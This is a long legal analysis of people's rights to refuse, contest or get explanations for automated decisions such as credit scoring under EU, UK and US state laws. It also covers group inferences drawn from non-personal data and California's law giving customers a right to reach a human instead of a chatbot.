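Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

The bank will most likely cite the contract. It has to show that it needs to automate the decision, not just that it needs to make one. In guidance from 2018, European data protection regulators said that an organisation should consider whether a less intrusive method would work, but accepted that the number of cases can make human involvement impractical. A lender with thousands of applications a day can reasonably argue this, but a local savings bank with ten a day has a weak case.

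The agency's position is more awkward because it has no contract with the borrower. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" data controller, so the agency could argue that the bank's contract is enough, though a judge might not accept that. Otherwise it needs her explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. Germany has a provision on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

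Consent is the only one of the three exceptions that depends on the loan applicant. If the bank relies on it, she can refuse in advance, and the bank should then offer her another way to apply, because her consent isn't free if the only alternative is no loan.

### What can she demand afterwards?

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, and she can give her side and contest the decision. She might explain that the agency has confused her with someone else, or that she repaid the debt that lowered her score. If the bank relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law has to set the safeguards. If no exception applies, the refusal was unlawful. She can then complain to a regulator, ask for a new decision by a person and claim compensation for any harm, but none of this entitles her to the €5,000.

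To contest a score, a person has to know what produced it. The Court of Justice dealt with this in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract because the agency's automated assessment suggested that she could not afford €10 a month. Austrian authorities and courts agreed that the agency owed her an explanation. But when she tried to enforce this, Vienna's city administration refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

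The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to say how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, our borrower could be told, "With one fewer missed payment, you would have passed."

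Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets, but the Court did not accept that a trade secret automatically justifies refusing a request. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Agencies therefore can't decide for themselves what to keep secret, but this adds another stage to a procedure that few people would start over a phone contract. The ruling concerns the information that people get about decisions covered by Article 22, and an agency can still try to show that its score was only one factor among many.

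### Explanations under other European rules

EU lawmakers have filled some of this gap for loans. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives a borrower rights whenever the check on her finances involves automated processing of her data, even if a human also took part. She can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. For a €5,000 loan this is more useful than Article 22, because she does not have to prove that the decision was solely automated. The directive also bars lenders from using social networks as a source when they assess borrowers. But the borrower can use her rights only after the assessment, and they apply only to credit.

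Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring and many systems used in recruitment, education and public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can do this even if an employee was involved in the decision. But Article 86 gives her no right to refuse the system or to have a human decide again, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such an explanation.

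It is also uncertain when people can start using Article 86. Lawmakers postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027, in changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. They did not postpone Article 86, which was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system. A bank could argue that the borrower has to wait until that definition applies.

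Convention 108+ protects people less than the GDPR does against automated decisions. It gives them a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". An organisation could therefore let software decide as long as the organisation considered the person's views. Even this right does not apply where a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The treaty's right to an explanation is broader than the GDPR's, because a person can ask for the reasoning behind any data processing whose results are applied to them, whether or not a human took part. The treaty's explanatory report gives credit scoring as an example.

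### Scores that nobody may use

EU law bans a few kinds of score outright, so people do not have to refuse them. Article 5 of the AI Act bans social scoring by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is either in a context unrelated to where the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A council that used AI to move someone down the housing list because she returned library books late would break the ban on both counts.

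The ban does not cover an ordinary credit score, because missed payments are relevant to whether someone will repay. It could apply if the agency also counted how often the borrower argued with her neighbours.

The same article prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling her or assessing her personality. The recitals give nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be enough. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

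Like the bans on manipulation, these bans protect people who never learn that they have something to refuse, such as a suspect whom the police scored without telling her. But the word "solely" leaves a loophole here too. A police force could add one weak fact about a recent burglary to a profile and claim that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. Judges should ask whether the added fact made a real difference to the result.

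### Britain and the EU's digital omnibus

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer has to fit a solely automated decision into one of the three exceptions. It needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as its legitimate interests. The strict conditions remain only for sensitive data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which puts regulators' earlier advice into law.

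A British borrower would hardly notice the change, because her bank would probably have relied on the contract before and she keeps roughly the same safeguards. It matters more for organisations that have no contract with the person, such as credit agencies, which previously needed consent or an authorising law. The change may also have unintentionally given people a way to object to some automated decisions. If a company now relies on legitimate interests to make one, the person can object under Article 21, and the company has to show compelling grounds for carrying on.

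In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in its "digital omnibus", a package that would simplify several digital laws. Its version of Article 22 would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed instead of beginning with a right. It would also let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Some business groups welcomed this as a clarification. But the change would remove the borrower's best argument against the local savings bank, which could automate its ten decisions a day without explaining why an employee could not make them.

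The member states' governments seem to have been unconvinced. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Every line can still change until Parliament and the governments agree, and the present Article 22 applies for now.

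### California and Colorado

California comes closest to letting people refuse in advance. Its privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare that a business makes without human involvement. The business must notify people before it uses the technology and let them opt out. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop within 15 business days.

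A large exception allows a business not to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will presumably prefer this, because only some of the people who get a bad result will appeal, whereas an opt-out requires a second process from the start. People dealing with these businesses can then challenge a decision only after it has been made. Other exceptions cover some decisions on hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work, if the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

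These rules would probably not help our borrower. California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what a bank collects for a personal loan. The rules mention lending, but they are likely to matter more to tenants and employees.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI systems, but it repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive". The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending court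 challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law.

The new Colorado law applies when software's output "materially influences" a decision about work, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare, education or essential public services, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so an employer can't avoid the law by having a manager approve the list. Organisations must provide notice before using the technology, but a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language.

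The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to override it, look at the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. But the organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the Colorado General Assembly did not define. The right to correct data also doesn't cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the agency recorded a payment as missed when the borrower had made it, she can have the record corrected. If the record is right but the agency drew an unreasonable conclusion from it, she can only ask for the human review.

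She cannot sue under the new law either. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The law also doesn't let her refuse the software beforehand. Colorado's general privacy act of 2021 lets people opt out of profiling for important decisions, as do similar acts in several other states, but it exempts banks that are subject to the federal financial privacy law.

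| Law | Who can use it | Before the decision | After the decision | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with serious effects | No refusal needed where the ban applies; she can withhold consent if the organisation relies on it | Ask for a human, give her view, contest the decision | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent |
| Convention 108+ | Anyone significantly affected by a solely automated decision | Have her views considered | Ask for the reasoning behind the result | A law that authorises the decision with safeguards |
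| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a decision using a high-risk system harmed them | Nothing | Ask for an explanation | Critical infrastructure; cases where other EU law already gives an explanation |
| UK rules since 2026 | Anyone facing a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Object if the organisation relies on legitimate interests | Ask for a human, give her view, contest the decision | Compelling grounds can defeat an objection |
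| California's rules | Consumers, employees and applicants of the businesses covered | Opt out | Opt out of further use, or appeal to a human if the business offers this instead | Human appeal, some work and admissions decisions, most bank data |
| Colorado's 2026 law | People with a bad outcome that software materially influenced | Read a notice | Get an explanation, correct data, ask for human review | Review only where commercially reasonable; separate rules for insurers and many healthcare providers |

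### What people think they can refuse

Many people believe they can opt out of solely automated decisions in advance, a right that most of these laws leave out. *How I Know For Sure* (Kaushik, Yao and colleagues, 2021), an online survey about such decisions under the GDPR, found this and several other misunderstandings. Respondents also expected not to know when an organisation was using automated decisions on them, which is a realistic worry.

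The mistake is understandable, because a "right not to be subject to" something sounds like a right to say no to it, and lawyers disagreed about the same words until the SCHUFA ruling. A person can refuse in advance if the organisation relies on her consent. More commonly, though, the bank relies on a contract, and she has to wait for the decision before she can ask for a human. A borrower who doesn't know this may apply without worrying, or waste time looking for an opt-out setting that does not exist.

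The problem probably extends beyond the GDPR. Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, examined 25 privacy laws from around the world and found that eight gave people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. They class this right as a general prohibition that people do not need to invoke. The prohibition protects people well where it applies, but anyone who wants to refuse a decision that falls under an exception has little to invoke.

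Respondents in the survey by Kaushik and colleagues also wanted to know how to get a better result next time. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly meets this need, since an agency can explain a score by saying what would have changed it. That explanation will help a borrower who was marked down for a missed payment, but it will be of little use if the reason was her age, which she can't change.

Lawmakers could bring the law closer to what people already expect. For example, they could require lenders to offer two options on the application form, an automated answer within a minute or an employee's answer within a week, and to charge the same for both. The employee could still look at the score, so borrowers would not gain a right to refuse prediction. But they could choose a human before the software had turned them down, when the employee would have no earlier refusal to defend.

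## Refusing when the data are not personal

A lender can use someone's address alone to decide what to charge her, by looking up how often people in her district have failed to repay. Those figures may contain no names. Yet most ways of refusing under present law, such as withdrawing consent or demanding a human decision, apply only when an organisation uses data about the person herself. If it does not, or can plausibly claim that it does not, she may have no legal way to refuse.

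### Browsers, districts and friends

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, imagines an online shop that finds people with a certain browser will pay more, and raises its prices for them without needing to know who they are. Companies have already set prices by location in a similar way. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online package depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price, although the company did not ask about ethnicity.

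Police can also treat people differently depending on their area. In the Netherlands they have used software that divides the map into 125-metre squares and estimates the risk of crime in each. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how such estimates can be self-confirming. If officers pay extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime, they record more crime there, and the records then seem to justify sending more officers. A resident may be stopped more often than someone across town, even though nobody has made a prediction about her individually.

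James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell estimated in 2019 that the posts of a Twitter user's contacts contain about 95 per cent of the information needed to predict what that user will write. They studied words, not illnesses or debts, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a company could guess those. If a company records such a guess about a named non-user, the guess is personal data and she can object to it, but she will rarely know it exists. If the company records only that people with certain kinds of friends tend to be in debt, the law may not apply until someone uses that pattern on her.

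The 2020 proposal included the words "also in case of non-personal data processing", which were meant to cover such cases. According to a footnote in the Council of Europe study, people also lose the transparency rights in Convention 108+ when the data are not personal, so someone who pays more because of her browser may never learn why. ALLAI observed in the Council of Europe drafting record that non-personal data often serve as a proxy for identifying someone anyway.

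### Where personal data end

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable, even without her name, if the organisation or someone else is reasonably likely to use means that would single her out. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying her through her internet provider. A shop that works out a visitor's district from her IP address may therefore briefly process personal data, even if it keeps only the district.

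The main recent ruling on this boundary is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, but a lower EU court annulled its decision.

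The Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not work out who had written them. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the writers when it collected the comments, which it could. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) describes this as a relative view of personal data, in which the same file can be personal data for one organisation but not for another.

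A person who wants to refuse should write to the organisation that collected her data under her name, preferably before it shares a coded copy. The recipient of that copy may be entitled to answer that it can't tell which record is hers.

In its digital omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if another organisation could or a later recipient might. An advertising firm that follows "user 48213" from site to site could then try to reject that person's objection by saying it cannot identify her. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change, and the head of the EDPS said that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance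 on Digital Omnibus*. EU governments had resisted the change since February 2026, and their October position keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation.

noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy proposed by members of Parliament. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's notice *Digital Omnibus* reported that the talks in Parliament had paused after disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The February 2027 target may therefore slip, and the existing definition applies in the meantime. But the definition matters most for coded records about individuals, as a table of district totals is not personal data under either version.

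### Training a model and using it on someone

Whether data protection law applies can change between training a model and using it on a customer. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a model that predicts that 80 per cent of people in a certain postcode pay their bills late. The model does not refer to a specific person, so it is not personal data. Once a firm applies it to a named applicant, the law applies again, and she has the same rights as anyone else a firm scores, including those under Article 22 if software alone refuses her. None of these rights lets her change the model itself. If the firm turns down everyone in the postcode, it also turns down the 20 per cent who pay on time.

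Models trained on personal data are harder to classify. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting its training data is insignificant. The GDPR no longer covers a model that passes this test, but it still covers personal data that a company later feeds into it. Someone who objects after training may therefore find nothing left to erase, even though the company still uses a model trained partly on her data.

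Sometimes personal data never reappear. A patrol visits a whole street, or an online shop raises its price before the visitor has typed anything. EU rules on online privacy help a little, because companies generally need consent to read information stored on a person's device. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that this applies whether or not the information is personal. But a browser automatically sends its name to websites, and it is debatable whether a shop that receives the name has "read" anything on the device.

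### One household in a thousand

Suppose the woman who needs a boiler lives in a district of 1,000 households. Her bank has a table showing that 120 of them defaulted on earlier loans, but not which ones. Using a model, the bank charges everyone there for a 12 per cent risk of default. If the bank loses the whole sum when someone defaults, that risk adds €600 to the cost of her €5,000 loan.

She has never missed a payment, and she withdraws her household's record in protest. She has to do this before anyone removes the names, because afterwards nobody could find it. The table now has 120 defaults among 999 households, or 12.01 per cent, so the charge goes up by 60 cents. If a household that defaulted had withdrawn instead, the rate would have been 119 out of 999, or 11.91 per cent, and everyone would have saved €4.40.

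Refusing as a group does not work much better. If a random half of the households withdrew, the bank would expect about 60 defaults among the remaining 500, which is still 12 per cent. Its margin of error would grow from about 2 percentage points to 2.8, which most lenders could accept. If 100 reliable households withdrew instead, there would be 120 defaults among the remaining 900, and the estimate would rise to 13.3 per cent for everyone, including those who had refused.

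Statisticians sometimes aim for this result. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting people in a dataset, requires the published findings to be almost the same whether or not any one person takes part. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth illustrate its limits with a smoker whose insurance premium goes up after a study shows that smoking causes cancer, even if he was not in the study. A right to withhold data cannot help the borrower much for the same reason. To change what she pays, the right has to cover how the bank treats her when she applies.

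### What might lower her price

She could ask for a right not to be treated on the basis of a group inference, which is a conclusion about her drawn from what is true of a group. The bank would then have to ignore her district. If it used each household's payment record instead, she and the other 879 reliable households would probably pay less. But they would have to hand over more personal data and accept the individual profiling that the right to be excluded is supposed to let them refuse. If the bank used no information about her, it would have to charge her an average for all its customers, which is an inference from a larger group.

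That average is also unstable if people can choose. Say the bank serves a second district of 1,000 households where only 20 defaulted, and every household in both districts borrows €5,000. The bank expects 140 defaults and losses of €700,000, so a single price for risk would be €350 per loan. Only people in the first district have a reason to refuse their district's price, so they would pay €350 while people in the second kept paying €100. The bank would collect €450,000 and be €250,000 short. It would have to keep raising the price for those who refused until they were paying €600 again.

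Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different remedy in 2019, a "right to reasonable inferences". It would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. A company would have to justify in advance why its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant, and how reliable the data and method are. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. The bank would do well on reliability, because with 1,000 households the true default rate probably lies between 10 and 14 per cent. It would do badly if 3 households out of 25 had defaulted, which is also 12 per cent, because the true rate could then be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The borrower's best argument is that an address is not an acceptable basis for pricing a loan, but no calculation can settle that, and she still pays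 the €600 if she loses.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff comes closest to describing what bothers her. In his account, predicting sensitive information about a person or group from many other people's data violates their "predictive privacy" if it happens without their knowledge or against their will and leads to decisions that affect their wellbeing or freedom. This applies even though the table has no names. Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have also proposed controls on the purposes for which organisations train and reuse models. If researchers had built the district model to study poverty, the bank could not simply reuse it to set prices. A bank that built its own model for lending would be harder to stop, unless lawmakers or a regulator rejected that purpose.

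Discrimination law helps if the district stands in for a protected characteristic. If most of the residents belong to an ethnic minority, the price may be indirect discrimination, even if unintended, unless the bank can show an objective and proportionate justification. The best precedent is *CHEZ* (2015), from Bulgaria. An electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere, because some residents had allegedly tampered with them. A shopkeeper complained that she could not read hers. She was not Roma, but the Court of Justice held that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered from the same measure as her neighbours. Her claim did not require proof that the company had processed her data.

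If the residents are simply poor, she is in a weaker position. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that discrimination law does not usually protect people on the basis of their financial status or the browser they use. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights is broader because its list of grounds ends with "other status", and in *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010) the Strasbourg Court accepted that this can include place of residence. Article 14 applies to states, so it may be more useful to someone whose street the police keep visiting, if she can link her complaint to another Convention right such as private life. A footnote in the Council of Europe study mentions a proposal by Janneke Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius for a general discrimination clause that people could also use against companies. The bank would then have to defend the district price in court, although showing that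 the 12 per cent figure is accurate might be enough.

The borrower would also struggle to prove her case alone, because she sees only her own price. An organisation could compare prices across districts. Under the EU's rules on representative actions, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without a mandate from the affected customers. Compensation is more difficult, because someone has to identify those customers. The Council of Europe's Social Charter, a treaty on social rights, has a similar procedure for collective complaints. Trade unions and certain other organisations can use it to complain about a state without presenting an individual victim. A successful collective case could end the district price for all 1,000 households, including those who had never heard of the case. But the organisation has to show that the bank broke a rule, and ordinary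 district pricing may not break any.

Lawmakers can also restrict the use of a factor for everyone. California's voters did this in 1988, when they required car insurers to give more weight to a driver's safety record, mileage and experience than to other factors, such as where she lives. If lenders could not use addresses, households in both of the bank's districts would pay €350. This is the most dependable way to lower the borrower's price, and it still works when many people benefit from it. However, households in the second district would pay €250 more, and the bank might look for a substitute, such as the shops where an applicant spends her money. A regulator would have to compare the prices people pay in each district as well as check the list of factors in the model.

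Of these options, only a limit on use is practical for patrols. The police can't skip one house on a street because its owner has refused.

### Ordinary statistics and insurance

Some people will object that a right this wide would cover almost everything, including a city planning bus routes from census figures and a doctor recommending screening at a certain age because the risk is higher in that age group. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 2003 that nearly all decisions rest on generalisations, including those that seem to be about an individual. Even when a bank looks at one person's clean payment record, it is relying on what people with clean records tend to do. The drafting states' 2021 complaints about vagueness are stronger here than they were for profiling with personal data.

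A GDPR recital describes processing for statistical purposes as producing aggregate results that are not used to support decisions about a particular person. Drafters could use this distinction to limit the right to cases where an organisation applies a group inference to a particular person and the effect is significant. A city could then still plan its buses, and researchers could publish default rates by district, but the right would apply when a bank used those rates to price a borrower's loan.

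It would also cover insurers, because they routinely apply group rates to individual customers. Zuiderveen Borgesius accepts that insurers need to distinguish between risks to some extent, and that it can be fair to charge high-risk customers more. But he warns that very fine distinctions can make insurance unaffordable for some people and undermine the sharing of risk that insurance is meant to provide. For instance, people in poor neighbourhoods with many burglaries may pay more to insure their homes. A personal right to refuse would not solve this, because the customers with the highest premiums would refuse first, as in the two districts.

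The law already limits some accurate group inferences in insurance. Sex helped to predict claims, but in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice still struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Insurers have had to offer equal premiums on new contracts since December 2012.

Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers sector-specific rules to a general rule on algorithms. Lawmakers would examine the principles behind a sector's existing rules and the risks that algorithms add, then decide whether the law needs to change. This seems the right approach to non-personal data too. A shop that sets prices according to the customer's web browser could reasonably be required to offer everyone the same price, because it would lose little except the chance to charge some people more. A lender that estimates risk has a better reason to treat customers differently, so lawmakers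 would have to decide which factors it may use and who should bear the cost of leaving the others out.

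## Reaching a human in customer and public services

A borrower who wants to know why her district pays more will probably start with the bank's helpline, where a chatbot may answer. If it cannot help, she has to reach a person before she can do much else. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes what happened to Amy Pollick after hackers took the $125 in her PayPal account. The company's automated assistant could not process her request and asked whether she wanted to talk to a person. She typed "Yes", but it made the same offer four times without connecting her to anyone.

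Pollick only wanted someone to deal with her problem. Most laws on human review would not have helped her, because she was not contesting an important automated decision. The 2020 proposal for a right to human contact covers people in her position but leaves almost all the practical details open.

### What the law has to settle

Drafters have to decide which organisations must provide a human, what a customer has to do to get one, and through which channel and how quickly the human must be available. They also have to decide what the human must be able to do, and what happens if the organisation fails to provide one.

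A gap in the law on any of these points can defeat the right. If the law does not define when a customer can ask for a human, a company can make customers finish a long questionnaire with the chatbot first. Without a time limit, a customer can wait all afternoon. If the law sets no requirements for what the human must be able to do, a company can employ someone to read out the chatbot's answers. And if the fine is lower than the wages saved, the company may prefer to pay it.

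### California's Right to Human Customer Service Act

The most detailed American law on the subject is California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual US revenue and protects people whose account address is in California. Some of the duties in the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, are strict, while others require a "good faith effort".

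| Duty | Result or effort |
|---|---|
| Never present a chatbot as a human, and disclose that it is a machine if a reasonable person would probably be fooled | Result |
| Give customers a simple way to request a human during business hours, on every platform the business uses for customer service | Result |
| Post the customer service phone number on the website, if the business sells online and has such a line | Result |
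| Connect the customer within 15 minutes of her request, or give her a specific appointment within one business day | Good faith effort |
| Keep each hold after connection to 15 minutes, and all the waiting to one hour | Good faith effort |

A business must therefore let customers ask for a human, but it only has to make a good faith effort to provide one. Its effort qualifies if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. A company with a sensible staffing plan has probably complied even if it can't meet demand on one bad day, but a company that never hired enough people to answer has not.

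Under the Act, customers can ask for a human with any commonly understood command, menu choice or spoken request, and they don't have to try the chatbot first. Pollick's "Yes" would clearly count if she lived in California. But PayPal could argue that the Act does not cover her account, because it applies only to services that customers pay for and excludes those that offer a free option. The exclusion is so badly drafted that a company with both a free version and a paid one could claim that even its paying customers have no right to a human.

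The channel rules have a similar weakness. A business does not have to open a phone line if it had none on 1 January 2027, as long as customers can promptly reach a human in some other way. The June version of the bill set that date at 1 January 2026, and by moving it, legislators gave companies three months after the signing to close their phone lines. The 15-minute limit also does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

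The human can be any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service. The definition does not require that person to have the power to issue a refund or change a decision, so a company could satisfy the Act with someone who can do neither.

The Act exempts hospitals when they communicate about healthcare, and telephone and water companies that comply with the state's own service rules. It also exempts credit agencies, so a Californian borrower could insist on reaching a human at a large bank but not at the agency that produced her credit score. All companies are excused during emergencies and network outages.

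Only a public prosecutor can enforce the Act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but it is unclear what counts as one violation. Neglecting 100 customers could cost a company up to $995,000 if a court counted each customer as a separate violation, or up to $5,000 if it treated the whole episode as a single first violation.

### What businesses objected to

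The first detailed version of the bill was much stricter. It gave companies five minutes to provide a human and required them to set up a complaints process, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid and argued that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals. Legislators raised the limit to 15 minutes, dropped the complaints process, and in April added the words "good faith effort". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledged that this greatly reduced the burden on business. The April draft would still have let customers choose between text, email and phone and find out how long they would wait, but legislators later dropped both provisions.

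CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, still opposed the bill in June on behalf of a coalition of business groups. It argued that human agents under time pressure make mistakes and show less empathy, and that companies need to put urgent cases, such as fraud, ahead of routine ones. It also wanted the duty to begin only after a chatbot had failed to solve the problem. Internet Works, an industry group, added that phone calls can be less secure than online tools for verifying customers' identities. It also feared that companies would replace useful chatbots with help pages if offering a chatbot brought expensive duties.

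Most of the bill's supporters were trade unions. Its sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, represents call-centre staff and openly wanted to protect their jobs as well as customers. The unions argued that people lose hours of work to chatbot loops, and that someone who cannot reach a pharmacist may be harmed as well as annoyed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) noted that companies could keep their chatbots under the bill.

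The objection about urgent cases was a good argument against a five-minute limit for everybody. It is much weaker against the final text, which lets a bank connect a fraud victim at once and give an appointment to someone who wants a new card. The final text also dropped any requirement to offer phone service where none exists. I think most customers would agree that the supporters were right about the chatbot-first rule, because a company could otherwise decide for itself when its chatbot had failed.

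### Twenty people on shift

Businesses also objected to the cost, which an example can put in proportion. Suppose a company's chatbot handles 10,000 chats a day, 8 per cent of customers ask for a human, and each conversation with an agent takes ten minutes. Agents would then handle 800 conversations a day, which take about 133 hours. They cannot be busy for a whole shift, because someone has to be free when the next request arrives. If they are busy 85 per cent of the time, the company needs about 157 paid hours a day, or roughly 20 people on eight-hour shifts.

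At an assumed cost of $30 an hour, this comes to about $4,700 a day, or 47 cents for each of the 10,000 chats. The total over 250 working days is just under $1.2 million, or 0.24 per cent of revenue for a company at California's threshold. The company would need a few more people to cover holidays and illness, though most companies of this size already employ some of these staff. A first fine of $5,000 would be slightly more than the cost of running this service for one day.

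Over a ten-hour day, 20 shifts put 16 agents on duty at any time. Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average and that nobody gives up. With 16 agents, customers would wait about a minute and a half on average, and fewer than 1% would wait longer than 15 minutes, compared with nearly 30% with 14 agents. Having two fewer agents on duty can therefore turn a good service into a bad one, so a prosecutor judging a company's good faith should ask for its staffing plan.

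Customers do not arrive at a steady rate. If requests doubled to 160 in one hour, 16 agents could handle only 96 of them, and the last customer in the queue would wait about 40 minutes. CalChamber warned that companies would have to staff for their busiest hour all day. The appointment option largely addresses this concern, because the company can call the remaining 64 customers back when demand is lower.

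### How many people would ask

The staffing estimate in the example depends heavily on the share of customers who ask for a human, which is set at 8 per cent. The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos paper in which 88 per cent of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35 per cent thought chatbots solved their problems effectively. If 88 per cent of the customers in the example asked for a human, the company would need about 216 people on shift instead of 20.

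That is unlikely, because people can state a preference in a survey without having to wait. In another survey, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81 per cent of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 16 per cent of that group, or about 13 per cent of everyone asked, would wait 11 minutes or more. The survey is weak evidence because the head of a company ran it and reported it in a business magazine, but it suggests California's 15 minutes is longer than most people are willing to wait.

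Experiments give a better idea of why people avoid machines. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbot sold as much as experienced employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. The sales talk was the same, so customers were apparently reacting to being told that the caller was a chatbot. This supports people who want to know what they are talking to, but it also means that people disliking chatbots is poor evidence that chatbots do the job badly.

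In experiments by Evgeny Kagan, Brett Hathaway and Maqbool Dada, people avoided a chatbot partly because it might fail and send them to a second queue. Guaranteeing a quick transfer to a human could therefore make customers more willing to try the chatbot first, which would save the company money.

Sometimes people prefer the machine. Jianna Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that shoppers embarrassed about a purchase, such as diarrhoea medicine, were more willing to deal with a clearly labelled chatbot than with a person. Aaron Garvey and colleagues found that customers responded better to a disappointing offer from an AI agent than from a human, because they did not suspect the AI of selfishness. They responded better to a surprisingly good offer when it came from a human. A right to choose fits these findings better than a rule that a human must always answer.

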